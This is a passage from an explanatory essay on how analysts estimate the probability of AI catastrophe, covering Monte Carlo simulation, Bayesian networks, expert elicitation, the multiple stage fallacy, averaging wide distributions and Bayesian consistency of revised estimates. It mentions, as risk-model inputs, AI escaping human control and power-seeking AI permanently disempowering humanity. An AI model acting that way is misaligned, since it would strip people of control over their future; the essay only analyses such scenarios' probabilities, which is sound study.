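Carlsmith also tried a rough Monte Carlo simulation, in which he gave each step a range of probabilities. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires two steps. An analyst thinks the probability of the first is either 20% or 60%, and that of the second either 10% or 50%, with both values equally likely in each case. The four combinations give a probability of catastrophe of 2%, 10%, 6% and 30%, and the average is 12%.

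A person can work that out by hand, but six steps with ten possible values each would have a million combinations. A computer instead picks a value for each step at random, multiplies the values, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The results form a distribution. If 25% of all combinations give a probability above some level, the share in the simulation will almost always be between 24% and 26%.

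The analyst also has to say whether the values for the steps are correlated. If a single cause made the steps both likely or both unlikely, the only possible results in the small example would be 2% and 30%, and the average would rise to 16%.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with an arrow from each fact to every other fact whose probability depends directly on it. Harriet already has a simple one. An arrow runs from the question of which model is right to the pace of progress, and another runs from it to catastrophe.

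Networks are most useful when several facts affect the same piece of evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system is unsafe and a 50% chance that its testing is good. If the system is unsafe, good testing raises an alarm 80% of the time and poor testing does so 20% of the time. If the system is safe, either kind of testing raises a false alarm 10% of the time.

The test raises no alarm. An unsafe system had a 50% chance of producing that result, averaged over the two kinds of testing, and a safe system had a 90% chance. The probability that the system is unsafe therefore falls from 20% to 12.2%. If an auditor then reports that the testing was good, it falls further, to 5.3%. If the auditor instead reports that the testing was poor, it rises to 18.2%. The auditor has learned nothing directly about the system, but the report changes how strongly the clean result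 supports the conclusion that the system is safe.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks for AI because an analyst can use them to model a catastrophe that has never happened. But the number of probabilities they require grows quickly. A yes-or-no fact that depends on three others needs eight, one for each combination, and a fact that depends on ten others needs 1,024.

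### Asking experts

For AI, most of those probabilities have to come from people's opinions. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn that a recent accident can distort an expert's estimates, because people judge an event more probable when examples come easily to mind. Estimates also depend on which experts are asked, and Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it.

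Analysts have developed formal procedures to limit such problems. In one, devised by the risk researcher Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions to which the analyst knows the answers. For each question they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding, and a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below. Over 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below the expert's low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Experts get more weight in the final result if they come close to this pattern and give narrow ranges, and no weight if they miss the pattern badly.

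Statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield framework, in which experts write down their judgements privately, then compare and debate them with a facilitator's help. The experts then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them.

Both procedures are harder to trust when the subject is AI catastrophe. Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real question, and someone who is good at predicting next year's AI test scores may have no special insight into the risk of extinction. A Sheffield panel doesn't need test questions, but if its members all share a mistaken assumption, discussion may only make them more confident.

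### The models so far

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to map the whole argument about AI catastrophe, including the disputes behind each step. The map was mainly qualitative, but the 2022 report on the project's first phase was still incomplete at 147 pages. Touzet and colleagues describe an earlier attempt, from 2017, in which Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew fault trees, without numbers, for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it.

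More recent models include numbers but cover much less. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each kind, it combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. It first estimates these figures for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents, published statistics and expert review. It then estimates how each figure changes when attackers have AI systems of a given ability.

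Murray and colleagues measure AI ability with two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts estimated how much AI at different levels of ability would help attackers, discussed their answers and then estimated again. The experts did this for only one of the nine kinds of attack, so to cover all nine, Murray and colleagues used language models in place of experts and had one human expert check for implausible answers. In seven of the nine attack models, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage.

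The results depend heavily on the language models that stood in for human experts. The models' estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities but often much lower for quantities, such as the number of attackers. The models also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI, where there is less experience to justify confidence. Another weakness is that neither set of tasks tests the ability to trick people, so the study used hacking scores instead. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that experts could see precisely where they disagree.

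Touzet and colleagues mention a comparable estimate for bioterrorism by Luca Righetti, which combines historical studies with experts' judgements and forecasts. They also describe a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others that uses broad bands of likelihood, because precise probabilities make little sense for unprecedented events.

The benchmark scores in the cyber models are easy to update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, solved about 20% of the Cybench tasks, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60%. An analyst can enter the higher score and get a new damage estimate, but that estimate still relies on the experts' existing opinions about what each score means for attackers. To test those opinions, someone would have to compare the predicted damage with the actual damage, then revise the assumed link between scores and damage if the two differed.

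That kind of revision is still mostly a plan. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on best practice, and listed validating and updating the models among the open questions. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report revised their figures for the separate steps, first after working as a team and again in May 2023, but they did so by judgement.

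### Paté-Cornell's levels

Touzet and colleagues use a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell to describe how thoroughly someone has dealt with uncertainty. The examples here apply it to AI.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | AI could escape human control |
| 1 | The worst case | Everyone dies |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit for the groups most at risk | The most damage an AI failure could do to one city's hospitals |
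| 3 | A single best estimate | "My p(doom) is 5.7%" |
| 4 | One curve for the whole range of damage | The chance of at least a million deaths, at least 800 million, and so on |
| 5 | Several curves, which show how far sources or experts differ | A separate curve for each expert |

Touzet and colleagues think that important decisions about AI call for the higher levels. For extinction, the important step is from level 4 to level 5. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so it has no range of damage to plot, and a level 4 analysis of extinction alone ends in one number, just like level 3. Harriet reaches level 5 only if she shows her three models and their weights along with the 5.7%.

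Murray and colleagues simulate each expert's answers separately and then pool the results into one distribution, which corresponds to level 4. Showing the experts' separate curves would bring it to level 5, and a reader could then see whether a wide range came from nine unsure people or from two confident groups that disagreed.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Some readers think Carlsmith's method made his estimate too low. In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one of them points out that a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 means 95% confidence that there won't be one, and finds this far too confident.

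In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes how multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages can produce a misleadingly small number. His example is Nate Silver's 2% forecast for Donald Trump's nomination, which gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages. After Trump had passed four, this implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for earlier successes, even when they know they should.

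He adds that people also err by overlooking routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages, and by avoiding probabilities near 100%. A forecaster who never gives any stage more than 80% can't get more than about 26% for six stages or 11% for ten, however likely the outcome is.

The usual reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities is a basic rule of probability theory, so it can't be a fallacy in itself. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complain that the name lets critics dismiss a forecast just for having stages, without finding a mistake in it. One recalls that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used the method all the time. A later article, *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, more cautiously calls the fallacy "purported". It says that 2% may have been reasonable in advance, and that Silver's error was probably giving Trump only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages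 even if he passed the first four.

Carlsmith knew about the problem and accepts that his total is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps. He says he would probably add a percentage point or two for that. He also tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, as he acknowledges, because he had become used to thinking in six steps and chose the numbers to be consistent.

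The superforecasters' overall probability of 1% is five times the product of their figures for the steps, which is 0.2%. This gap could arise without any forecaster making a mistake, because the figures are medians, and the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. One says 20% and 90%, another says 90% and 20%, and the third says 20% for both. The median is 20% for each step, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, and the median of those is 18%.

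Splitting a question up can also make the answer too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this happens when someone lists many separate routes to a disaster and slightly overestimates the probability of each. Such a list deserves as much suspicion as a long list of obstacles to disaster. For example, twenty independent routes with a 1% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one leads to disaster. Putting each at 3%, which hardly feels different, raises the answer to 46%.

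### Models nobody has thought of

Harriet's weights of 5%, 70% and 25% add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for the possibility that all three of her models are wrong. Engineers have a version of this problem even with nuclear reactors, but Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical methods work reasonably well there because engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail. General-purpose AI can fail in many more ways, and it operates in settings that nobody can list beforehand. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own report, suspecting that detailed visions of the future like his generally turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered.

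Leaving out the possibility that every model is wrong can badly distort an update. Suppose an event occurs that had a probability of 2% under Harriet's runaway model and 0.1% under each of her other two. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the runaway model from 5% to 51%, because the event was 20 times as likely under that model as under the others. But the event was unlikely under all three, so it would be sensible to doubt them all.

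Harriet could set aside 10% for "none of these". If she gave the event a 10% chance in that case, then after the event she would be 85% confident that her models were all wrong and would give the runaway model only 8%. But she would have to make up that second 10%, because nobody can derive predictions from a model that doesn't exist yet. She would also have to choose a probability of catastrophe for "none of these", and depending on her choice, her p(doom) before the event could be anywhere from 5.1% to 15.1%. Setting weight aside still makes her more cautious, and a surprise would prompt her to look for a new model instead of picking the least bad old one.

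### False authority and hard work

A simulation can make a guess look like a measurement. If someone invents six ranges and runs 10,000 trials, the computer will produce a smooth curve and an average to several decimal places. More trials make the calculation more exact but add no information about AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says that distributions prevent the false precision of single numbers, but this is true only if the experts' ranges are wide enough. A narrow, invented range may mislead people more than a bare guess, because it looks as though somebody has already dealt with the uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. They still favour numbers for AI risk, partly because later evidence can show which of them were wrong.

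The work is also slow and expensive. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument and forecast when AGI will arrive and whether it will cause a catastrophe. A full revision would mean consulting many of the same people again, whereas anyone can change their p(doom) from 10% to 15% in minutes.

Analysts can save some of this effort by first asking which probabilities would change a decision. If a government would adopt the same policy at any probability between 2% and 20%, and every value the analysts consider plausible is within that range, it has no reason to pay for a more exact estimate.

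## What happens when a very wide distribution is reduced to its average?

Someone who has built a distribution usually still has to give one number, because a journalist asks for it or a decision depends on it. Harriet's three models averaged 5.7%, although the model she found most likely implied only 1%. If a distribution covers dozens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten), its average can be many orders of magnitude higher than its typical value.

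### The humble cosmologist

*The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* gets its name from an imaginary interview. A journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our world is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist would rather say "I don't know", but when pressed, he says he doesn't know the order of magnitude. He gives a 1% chance that the probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on, up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%.

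The newspaper then announces that he predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. He protests that his median was 10⁻⁵⁰.

The journalist's arithmetic is right. Probabilities in the top slice, from 10% to 100%, average about 39%, so the 1% weight on that slice contributes 0.39 percentage points. Each lower slice, starting with 1% to 10%, contributes a tenth as much as the one above it. The average is therefore 0.434%, or 1 in 230. Nine tenths of it comes from the top slice, and the cosmologist puts almost 98% of the weight on probabilities below it.

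A general formula shows where the 230 comes from. If x is the unknown probability and a is the lowest value he considers, equal weight on every order of magnitude means a density of 1/(x ln(1/a)) between a and 1. The mean is then:

∫ₐ¹ x × 1/(x ln(1/a)) dx = (1 − a)/ln(1/a) ≈ 1/ln(1/a)

The approximation holds when a is small. For a = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, ln(1/a) is about 230. The answer therefore depends on where he stops counting.

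| Lowest probability considered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10% | 21.5% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001% | 4.3% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.43% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 0.043% |

The cosmologist chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as his lower limit because it seemed ridiculously small. One in ten billion might have seemed small enough too, and would have made his average ten times higher. A commenter on the post points out that there is no natural lower limit, and that the mean falls towards zero as the limit does. On that reasoning, a cosmologist who was too uncertain to set any lower limit would put the risk at zero.

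### Whether to press the button

titotal tests the average with a decision. An inventor has secretly built a device that would make any simulators want to protect us for ever, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. The cosmologist has five minutes to decide whether to use it, and nobody will ever be able to build another. If he goes by his average, he should press the button, because that cuts the risk from 1 in 230 to 1 in 1,000. titotal would refuse.

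The objection is that averaging gives too much weight to threats that nobody can disprove. Astronomers have evidence that the chance this century of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is around 1 in a million. The cosmologist has no evidence of simulators, yet his average puts the risk from them thousands of times higher.

One reply is to accept the average. The cosmologist gave a 1% chance to a world in which shutdown is at least 10% likely, so his overall probability can't be anywhere near 10⁻⁵⁰. A commenter who takes this side suspects that the case feels like a paradox because the cosmologist never believed the 1%. He could check by imagining an urn with one red ball among a hundred, where drawing the red ball brings a 39% chance of extinction. If he would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk to avoid that draw, but not to avoid the simulators, he doesn't really believe there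 is a 1% chance that shutdown is at least 10% likely.

The other reply is to deny that his distribution expresses ignorance. Statisticians have a standard way to start with as little information as possible, called the Jeffreys prior. For the chance x of a yes-or-no event, its density is 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is symmetric between yes and no, so its mean is 50%. The cosmologist would find 50% even more absurd than 1 in 230, which shows that he isn't completely ignorant.

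The commenter who raises the Jeffreys prior thinks his starting probability that we live in a simulation should be extremely low, because most claims that could be true are false, such as the claim that the universe rides on the back of a giant turtle. He also thinks that philosophers have given a specific argument that we live in a simulation, which should raise the probability by some amount. He doesn't know how much, and he can't find out by spreading his weights evenly over orders of magnitude.

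The two replies are compatible. The average follows from the weights, so anyone who dislikes it has to change the weights. In a distribution this wide, only the weights on the highest probabilities affect the average much. The cosmologist could redistribute the weight below one in a billion without visibly changing the result.

The average can also mislead when it is used to calculate the risk over many years. Another commenter treats 0.434% as a yearly risk and objects that the universe could hardly have survived 13.8 billion years of it. The objection would be right if the yearly chance were known to be 0.434%. But the cosmologist puts about 90% of his weight on chances below one in ten billion, so if the yearly chance never changes, he should give the universe about a 90% chance of lasting this long. If he then counts its survival as evidence, his average for next year falls from 1 in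 230 to about 1 in 3 trillion. How much weight he should give that evidence is disputable, because if the universe had ended, nobody would be there to ask.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses a wide distribution to estimate the risk from AI. Its author, a health economist, wrote it for a contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. The fund had estimated a 15% chance that AGI, once invented, would cause a catastrophe, and said that a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans. The essay argues that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

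The data came from 42 people in online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's report. Their estimates were conditional on AGI existing and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately cause with it.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
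| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

The author then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 5,000 trials, taking the probability of each step from a randomly chosen respondent's answer. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline figure, a 1.6% risk of catastrophe, is the geometric mean of the results.

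The simulation produces many low results because a single low answer makes the whole product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise that, even at 100%. The author correctly points out that people who multiply one best guess per step miss this.

The 1.6% is harder to defend. It is based on a geometric mean, which for 5,000 numbers is the 5,000th root of their product. The author took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same results is 9.65%, about six times as high. Even without that figure, a reader could tell that 1.6% is not an ordinary average, because the 5% of results that are 50% or higher would alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to one.

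Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns. One has 1 red ball in 100 and the other has 49 in 100. The chance of drawing red is 25%, which anyone could confirm by repeating the procedure many times, but the geometric mean of the two urns' odds gives a probability of 9%. A bet that wins $80 on red and loses $20 otherwise is worth $5 on average. A person who believed the 9% would turn it down, expecting to lose $11 on average.

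The simulation method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. In that problem the mean can mislead, because the average number of civilisations doesn't determine the chance that there are none. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of finding nobody. The AI simulation instead produces probabilities of the event itself, so averaging them does give the event's probability.

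The geometric mean is better suited to combining several people's forecasts. On closed Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds has scored slightly better than the ordinary mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against using it when someone has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. In that case, the geometric mean gives 3.2% and the ordinary mean gives 5.5%.

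The better answer depends on what the experts' figures represent. If exactly one expert has the right model, and each is equally likely to be that one, 5.5% follows from the rules of probability. If both have weighed much the same evidence and made separate errors, 3.2% may be the better forecast. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes its simulated results as different worlds, one of which is ours, so the ordinary mean is correct there. However, the paper discourages readers from putting much weight on the 1.6% and places more importance on the shape of the distribution.

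### When steps rise and fall together

The distribution's shape and its ordinary mean also depend on the choice to draw each step's probability separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| Relation between the steps | Possible products | Mean product |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% |
| Always both high or both low | 1%, 81% | 41% |
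| Always one high and one low | 9% | 9% |

The geometric mean of 10% and 90% is 30%, and 30% times 30% is 9%. The geometric mean of the products in each row is also 9%. So the geometric mean is the same however the steps are related, although in this example the relation can raise the probability of catastrophe from 9% to 41%.

Drawing the probability of each step separately from the survey mixes different people's answers. If one respondent gives 10% at all six steps and another gives 99%, multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. A simulation that mixes their answers averages 2.6%, because most of its imaginary respondents give 10% at some steps and 99% at others.

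Something similar happened with the real answers. When the author multiplied each person's own six figures, the ordinary mean was about 17%, compared with just under 10% in the simulation. The two means aren't perfectly comparable because some respondents skipped questions, but mixing different people's answers seems to have lowered the mean by nearly half.

It is less clear that mixing them was a mistake. Some people are gloomy about every question, and separating their answers might correct for that. But the steps may also share real causes. For example, if nobody understands how advanced AI works, it will be harder to build safely and harder to stop once it misbehaves. The author acknowledges this, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

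A few low answers also have a large effect on the geometric mean. Removing extreme answers, including the lowest tenth, raised it to about 7%. With only the self-described experts' answers, 35% to 40% of the results were below 3%, so a low-risk world was no longer more likely than not.

All these figures treat disagreement between people as uncertainty about the world, although one number per person doesn't show how unsure anyone was, a problem the AI Impacts surveys share. The 51% is how often multiplying randomly mixed estimates from 42 people gives a result below 3%.

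The author compares our position with that of a homeowner who has heard about a bad local electrician. The house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if he did the wiring, and a 1% chance if he didn't. The owner can find out who did the work, then sell the house or stop worrying. The comparison shows why a distribution can be more useful than its average, but it works because the owner can check who the electrician was. In the simulation, a low-risk world is only a run in which the computer drew somebody's low answer. To make it more than that, the author would have to say what is different about such a world, for example that people can contain a misbehaving AI, and how anyone could tell.

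### When the argument itself may be wrong

Averaging can also correct a probability that is too low because it leaves out the possibility of a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one, the full probability is:

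P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a reader thinks the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The reader's total probability of catastrophe should be just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

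A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Even experts who know the stakes can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

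Particle colliders provided the paper's main examples. One analysis put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people would find themselves on a surviving planet however common such disasters were. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

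*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. A figure that small is almost no guide to the total probability of disaster, which also depends on the chance that the reasoning behind the figure is wrong. If that chance were one in a million, and the chance of disaster in that case were also one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is at least 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure.

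Doubt about an argument that implies a probability of one in a billion should raise the estimate. Although an unknown flaw could also mean the true probability is lower, it can be only very slightly lower, whereas it could be much higher. For the same reason, doubt about an argument for 99.99% should lower that figure. An estimate near the middle of the range barely moves. Ord and colleagues mention a change from 10% to 10.001%.

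Although every argument could be flawed, research can help make a risk acceptable by adding independent arguments. If two unrelated arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the reader's total estimate of the risk would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Someone who thinks the paper is 90% likely to be mistaken should still raise their probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

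The formula's weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this probability is for the Large Hadron Collider, yet the total depends almost entirely on it. If the reader put it at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would go back to one in a billion. Like the cosmologist's top slice, it is a guess about the least understood case, and it determines the average. The formula therefore can't show that a risk is high, but people who use it have to consider what a mistake in the argument would mean before they adopt a tiny calculated figure as their credence.

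For AI, the correction matters mainly to sceptics. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% because of an argument that today's methods can't produce dangerous systems. If they allow a 2% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, their estimate should rise to about 0.3%. But if Harriet raised the one in a trillion in her hype model to 1 in 10,000, her 5.7% would go up by only 0.0025 percentage points.

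### When the mean is the right number

The mean is the right number for someone who has to make a single choice now, if they stand by the weights and the result depends only on whether the catastrophe happens. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that there is no alternative to rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. It also answers the common worry that a story about a huge disaster could justify almost anything, however improbable the story, by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works for Harriet's 5.7%, most of which comes from a model she can describe and defend, but it wouldn't help the cosmologist, who can't say why his top slice should get 1% rather than a millionth of that.

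If there is time to learn more before acting, the mean isn't enough to choose the best action. Suppose the cosmologist could find out whether the true probability is in his top slice before deciding whether to use the device. He would press the button only if it was. His overall risk of extinction would then be about 0.04%, compared with 0.1% if he pressed it at once and 0.43% if he never did. To see the value of waiting, he has to look at how his weights are spread.

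The mean is the wrong input when a decision depends on how long something will last. Suppose a dam has either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of failing each year, and both are equally likely. The chance that it fails next year is 5.05%, and people living below it should act on that figure. But a planner who treated 5.05% as the fixed yearly chance would expect the dam to last about 20 years. The correct expectation is 505 years, the average of 10 years (if the yearly chance is 10%) and 1,000 years (if it is 0.1%).

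"1 in 230" can also mislead readers because it looks like the chance of dying in some well-studied kind of accident, and nothing in the headline shows that it comes almost entirely from a 1% guess. A commenter on the cosmologist's case suggests reporting instead that an expert sees a 1% chance that we live in a world where the risk is high. The average is the same, but readers of the original headline would probably ask how to prevent a shutdown, while readers of this version would be more likely to ask whether the 1% is justified.

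## Do people's revisions of these estimates pass tests of Bayesian consistency?

Nobody can check the cosmologist's 1 in 230, or most p(doom) figures, against the outcome. But many people give a p(doom) more than once, and anyone can check whether one person's successive figures are consistent with Bayesian updating.

### Today's credence as an average of tomorrow's

Suppose someone with a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe thinks there is an even chance that a new safety report will raise it to 18%. To be consistent, they must expect it to fall to 2% otherwise, because their current credence should equal the average of the two possibilities. If they expect to stay at 10% when the news is good, the average is 14%, and their credence should already be 14% before they read the report.

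This follows from the way probabilities add up. With C for the catastrophe and E for bad news in the report:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

Someone who uses Bayes' rule will adopt P(C | E) if they learn that E is true and P(C | not E) if they learn that it is false. The right-hand side is therefore the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A consistent Bayesian's present credence equals this average. This equality is called the martingale property. Harriet gave a 34.5% chance to a fast year, which would raise her credence to 12.4%, and a 65.5% chance to a slower one, which would lower it to 2.2%. The weighted average is 5.7%, which equals her credence at the time, so her figures satisfy the property.

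The rule requires the possible changes in a person's credence, weighted by their probabilities, to average zero, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result. They can be 99% sure that their credence will rise, because the likely rise of one point is balanced by a 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

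Under Bayesian consistency, larger rises in a credence have to be less likely. The chance that a credence will ever reach x times its present value is at most 1 in x, so someone who now puts a claim at 10% can give at most a 20% chance that they will ever put it at 50%.

### Worry that people could have seen coming

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith says he noticed that many people, himself included, become much more worried about catastrophe after trying a newly released AI model. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But some of them had expected AI to improve about this fast, so trying it should not have made them much more worried.

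His example uses GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be frighteningly clever. They will put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 feels remote, so they say 10%. If asked to consider the two cases separately, they may guess that a frightening GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, which gives 18% overall.

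A bet could exploit the mistake. Because they expect to be at 20%, they would agree now to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out frightening, where the ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. When the model arrives they are at 50%, so they have to sell for $30 something they now value at $50. (The example has to assume that somebody could collect.)

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his 2021 report. He gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant systems and put the total risk at 5%, which implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that by machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

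The limit on large rises matters most for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Anyone who holds that estimate consistently can expect at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever raising it to 0.2%. Thorstad also doubts that it makes sense to estimate AI risk at all, so he might reject the exercise. Someone else whose estimate is below 0.1% might say it would rise above 1% if a leading scientific journal published the case for worry. If they think such an article is 10% likely, their estimate should already be above 0.1%. The limit applies equally to pessimists, so someone at 99.99% can expect at most a 1% chance of ever coming down to 99%.

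Some predictable increases are consistent, as in an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. A passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill them, so their credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger is therefore 80% sure that there will be no sign and that their credence will rise to 10%.

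Many people think advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably turn out fine. They should expect to become more worried as it approaches, but only by a limited amount. If someone estimates a 5% risk, all of which depends on AI systems that have a 65% chance of arriving, the arrival of those systems should by itself raise the estimate to 7.7%. A jump to 50% would need further evidence that the person had thought unlikely.

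### When a broken rule is no sign of a mistake

Someone whose current estimate conflicts with the one they expect to hold later has to decide which to change. A person who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they would be wrong to adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith tends to trust his later self about AI because that self will have seen more, and he thinks this should hold even when the later self is calmer. A commenter on the essay replies that people can't consult their future feelings, and that only the reasons they have today should count. But a person's guess about how they will react is also a belief they hold today, so if it conflicts with their p(doom), at least one of their beliefs needs to change.

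Another difficulty is that people's estimates change from day to day without any news. Carlsmith has days when he can't see how things could go well and days when the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so each figure reflects whichever considerations they remember at the time. If so, the daily figures are noisy readings of one underlying opinion, and an average of several would describe that opinion better than the latest figure.

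Predictable errors can also come from good Bayesian reasoning about something that changes slowly. Errors in professional forecasts of interest rates look irrational because they tend to repeat and the forecasters' own revisions help to predict them. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) show that Bayesians would make the same errors if they had to learn from the data how the economy works. Their 2022 slides on this research cite the economist Anna Cieslak's point that a statistician who finds such a pattern has the benefit of hindsight.

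Harriet could be in the same position. Three fast years in a row would take her p(doom) from 5.7% to 36.9%, but she gave that run only a 7% chance at the start. A critic looking back might still say that each rise was a reason to expect the next. The martingale property, however, applies to the average over all the futures she thought possible, and she lives through only one of them. A long run of increases is therefore weak evidence that someone's estimates are inconsistent if the news surprised them, and stronger evidence if they had predicted it.

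The rule also assumes that people have already thought of every hypothesis. Suppose Harriet hears about Omar's gradual model, with its 57% chance of catastrophe. She gives it a 10% weight and scales down her other weights. Her p(doom) rises from 5.7% to 10.8%, although she hasn't observed anything about AI. Her old estimate was an average that didn't include this possibility, so the martingale property doesn't apply to the change. But if she notices that new ideas have raised her estimate five times in a row, she has some reason to expect a sixth increase, and she should probably raise her estimate now to allow for it.

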